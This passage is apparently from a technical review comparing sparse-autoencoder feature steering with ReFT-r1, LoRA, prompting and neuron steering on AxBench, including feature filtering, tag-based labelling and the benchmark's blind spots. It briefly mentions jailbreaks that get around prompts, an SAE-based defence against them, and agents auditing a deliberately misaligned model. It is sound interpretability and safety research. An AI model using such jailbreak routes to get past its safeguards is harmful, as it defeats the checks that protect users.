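ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, is the most informative rival, because when it steers it does exactly what SAE steering does: it adds a multiple of one direction to the residual stream. Only the way it finds the direction w is different. During training, it measures how strongly each token's activation $h_t$ points along w, averages the k largest values, and pushes every token by that amount:

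$$a_t = \max(0,\ h_t \cdot w) \qquad\qquad h_t' = h_t + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{top } k} a_t\Big)\, w$$

Training adjusts w to make the example answers more probable under this push, with a penalty on activity outside the top k. The resulting direction scored 0.630 at the layer where the SAE's directions scored 0.191, so a limit on what adding a single vector can do doesn't explain the weak SAE result.

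The SAE was also at a disadvantage because the other methods learned each concept from its description, while each SAE feature was scored on whether it produced the concept its label named. A feature with a wrong label scored poorly even if its direction steered cleanly towards something else. This is a fair test of choosing features by their published labels, but it underrates directions whose labels are wrong.

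### Dropping the features that don't steer

Arad and colleagues replied that Wu and colleagues had steered with many features that have little effect on the output. They reran the benchmark on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with a high enough output score. This score measures how much amplifying a feature promotes the tokens associated with it.

| SAE steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
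| Wu and colleagues, all features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report this as a two- to threefold improvement, measured from the original scores to those of their filtered features. Filtering multiplied the score of their own unfiltered run by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the gain appeared before filtering, and they suggest that it came from drawing different instructions or from an unstable judge. At layer 31, repeating the experiment without filtering added 0.247 to the score, three times as much as the filter did. They took the scores for the rival methods from the original paper, and a rerun might have raised those too.

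They also say that at layer 20, filtered features reach 90.7% of the performance of the best method that works on internal activity. That compares them with LoRA, which scored 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored higher, at 0.630, and the ratio to its score is 87%. At layer 31, filtered features beat ReFT-r1 by 0.470 to 0.401, but LoReFT and prompting scored much higher than both.

The filter also removes concepts from the test along with their features. The other methods were tested on every concept, while the filtered SAE score averages only those whose features passed. The higher average doesn't help someone who wants the model to discuss an excluded concept. The filter is still useful because it identifies in advance which features are unlikely to work.

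### Labelling features from tagged posts

If published labels are part of the problem, better labels should help. *Steering LLMs?*, from May 2026, gets its labels from people instead of language models. It uses Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts by subject, and applies the following procedure separately to each of 11 forums.

1. Run Gemma 2 9B over the posts and record the share of tokens in each post on which each SAE feature is active.
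2. Treat each feature as a detector that flags a post when this share exceeds a threshold, and try thresholds from 5% to 95%.
3. Compare the flagged posts with the posts that carry each tag, and score the match.
4. Discard tags with too few posts (the cut-off was 50) and features with an output score below 0.001.
5. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

The match score is a version of F1, a standard measure that balances missed posts against false alarms:

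$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + k\,FP + FN} \qquad\qquad k = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

TP is the number of tagged posts the feature flags, FN is the number of tagged posts it misses, and FP is the number of untagged posts it flags. π is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a fixed reference share, here 0.001. The factor k makes scores comparable between common and rare tags and also makes the test strict.

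Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts carry the tag "baseball", so that k is about 10. One feature flags 60 of them and 10 other posts, while a second flags 40 of them and no other posts. The first feature has the higher ordinary F1, 0.71 against 0.57. With the adjusted score, the first falls to 0.46 and the second stays at 0.57, so the second ranks higher. *Steering LLMs?* suggests that the stricter score works because people tag a post's main subject and leave out subjects it mentions in passing.

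With these labels, SAE steering on several forums scored about as high as LoRA did in the original AxBench. Prompting still scored higher overall, but SAE steering nearly matched it on the concept rating, so most of prompting's remaining advantage must be in fluency and in answering the instruction.

The comparison with LoRA is weak because LoRA was scored on the original concepts, not the tags. Tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many Gemma Scope labels, and prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the original labels. LoRA might have improved too if it had been trained on the tags.

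The method also loses part of what made SAEs attractive, because it needs thousands of posts that people have already sorted and can only name features for subjects that someone has tagged. It also relied on judged text, since its settings were tuned by hand on seven of the forums to raise the concept rating of steered answers. The tuning did not use the other four forums or one of the two layers. However, the tags already existed, and one set of posts can label many features at once.

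Features selected without the output score steered almost as well, which was unexpected because no other part of the procedure measures a feature's effect. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that a feature's activity predicts its effect poorly. Topics may be an easy case, because a feature that is active throughout posts about baseball plausibly also helps the model write them. The same can't be assumed for honesty or caution.

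*Steering LLMs?* also found that the judge sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to text that plainly contained the concept. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates gave some aspects of the answers higher ratings than a model judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured any one steering method.

### Steering with single neurons

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic steered with MLP neurons instead of features from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, and that vector can serve as a steering direction. These vectors are already part of the model, so they need no extra training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chooses the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them, and a readout of what their output vectors contribute to the prediction.

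In open-weight models, neurons chosen this way steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They were less effective at detecting harmful text, where they generally did better than keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As with SAE features, success at steering behaviour does not show how the steering affects the model's arithmetic.

The readout matters because the inputs that activate a neuron can be as misleading as those that activate an SAE feature. Shone and Dunlap's companion article describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" both in questions about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and in questions about who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron's automated description doesn't mention the name. The neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, so steering towards "John" would require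 subtracting its vector. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make the choice of layer matter less.

### A direction that improved mathematics

Most comparisons ask how little harm a method does. In one recent case, steering made a model better at mathematics. GPT-6 Astra, asked to improve the mathematical performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, wrote a short program that changed some of the small model's weights. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit amounts to steering. If an MLP layer multiplies its neuron activations a by a matrix W, then adding the product of two vectors to that matrix gives

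$$(W + d\,u^{\top})\,a = Wa + (u \cdot a)\,d$$

Astra noticed that Qwen often got stuck in loops, and built a direction d from short synthetic texts with and without repetition. This worked substantially better than building d from Qwen's own answers. The modified layer adds a multiple of d to the residual stream, and the multiple depends on the current activations. Training the vector that sets this multiple improved the results further.

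Steering therefore doesn't have to reduce capability. But this edit removed a fault that kept the model from giving answers it was capable of, which is different from adding a tone or a subject to answers that were already good. The direction came from contrasting examples, without the use of an SAE.

### What a good AxBench score leaves out

AxBench does not test knowledge or reasoning. Its instruction rating measures whether an answer relates to the request, so a fluent, relevant answer with the wrong facts can get full marks. For example, when O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini, it answered that a building with 120 flats had 270 empty ones, which a judge following AxBench's criteria could mark as relevant and fluent.

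AxBench adds to the problem by choosing the steering strength with the best combined score, which doesn't measure whether the model can still do arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small increase in a refusal feature's clamp value cut the GSM8K score from 61% to 7%. If a collapse like that happened while the text still read well, AxBench would choose a strength beyond it.

This gap affects every method in the table, including fine-tuning. A LoRA adapter trained on 72 answers about baseball might also make a model worse at mathematics, and AxBench wouldn't show it. AxBench ranks methods by how well they put a concept into a readable answer. Ranking them by how well they preserve capability could produce a different order, as Yang and colleagues found when the order of methods changed from one measure to another.

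AxBench also tests only whether a method can add a named concept to answers that wouldn't normally contain it. SAE features may work better for suppressing a fault, such as Qwen switching into Chinese, because the relevant feature is already active and steering can keep its activation within the normal range.

### The case for SAE features

The strongest argument for SAE features is that they can help developers find problems nobody has identified yet. AxBench gives every method a description of the concept, but a developer with a misbehaving model may not have one. With a dictionary, the developer can list the features active in a bad answer and look for something unexpected. *i am the golden gate bridge*, a commentary on the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, calls this capacity for surprise "a big deal". A dictionary needs to be trained only once per model, and some models already have public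 ones.

A reviewer can also inspect a change made with SAE features by looking up the clamped feature, reading the passages that activate it and checking exactly how far it was moved. Fine-tuning spreads its change over many weights, so it can't be inspected this way. Prompts are readable, but users can get around them with jailbreaks, which Wu and colleagues cite as one reason to seek alternatives. An SAE-based defence can resist some jailbreaks better, as CC-Delta did.

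The third use of feature steering is to test an explanation of what a feature represents. Such a test can tolerate clumsy prose and bad arithmetic, and it hardly matters if a prompt steers the model better. If researchers think a feature represents baseball, and turning it up makes the model write about baseball, they have evidence that a description of the feature's activating passages can't supply. *Steering LLMs?* makes this argument while conceding that feature steering, which it calls an exercise in "controlled damage", makes the model less useful in production. It argues that steering is still valuable in research because a label that merely reflects quirks of one dataset is unlikely to pass the test.

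### The case against

Finding SAE features without labelled examples saves little money, because a language model can write the examples once someone can describe the behaviour they want. In AxBench, each generated example cost less than $0.00006, so the 144 examples for a concept cost less than a cent, and those for all 500 concepts cost less than five dollars. Directions trained on these examples also steered better than the SAE's. Label-free discovery is therefore useful for finding a behaviour, but it gives little reason to keep using the SAE's direction to control it.

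Like SAEs, the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can discover things without labels. They consist of two copies of a model. One describes an internal activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards an accurate rebuild, so it needs no labels. On a benchmark where agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool beat the baselines. However, the tool produces descriptions rather than a ready-made list of directions to turn up or down.

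A feature's readable label is useful only if it is correct, and a label that describes when the feature is active may reveal little about what steering with it does. Hewitt advises researchers to expect that a network may process any intervention in a complex way, and to rely on strong evaluations instead of a direction's apparent meaning. Other methods can be readable too. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) found in *ExpertLens* that the neurons picked out by activation steering methods are highly interpretable.

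Steering is an incomplete causal test. If pushing along a direction produces baseball text, the direction can cause such text, but the model may not use it when writing about baseball without steering, because a large push creates activity that ordinary text never does. Suppressing the feature while the model is already discussing baseball would be better evidence. If steering fails to produce baseball text, the feature's label could be wrong or the steering strength badly chosen.

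*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems and measuring progress empirically. By that standard, a tool that controls a model less well than a prompt does is worth using only for what it helps researchers discover.

Whether SAE features differ much from individual neurons is disputed. According to the summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata's essay reported that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. If that held generally, there would be little reason to train an SAE. But in Claude 3 Sonnet, most of the sampled features had no closely matching neuron. Working with neurons directly has drawbacks too, since larger models use more of them at each token, as inneratom-ai found. A direct test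 would steer the same behaviours in one model with the best neuron and the best SAE feature separately, match the size of the effect, and compare how well the model still does mathematics.
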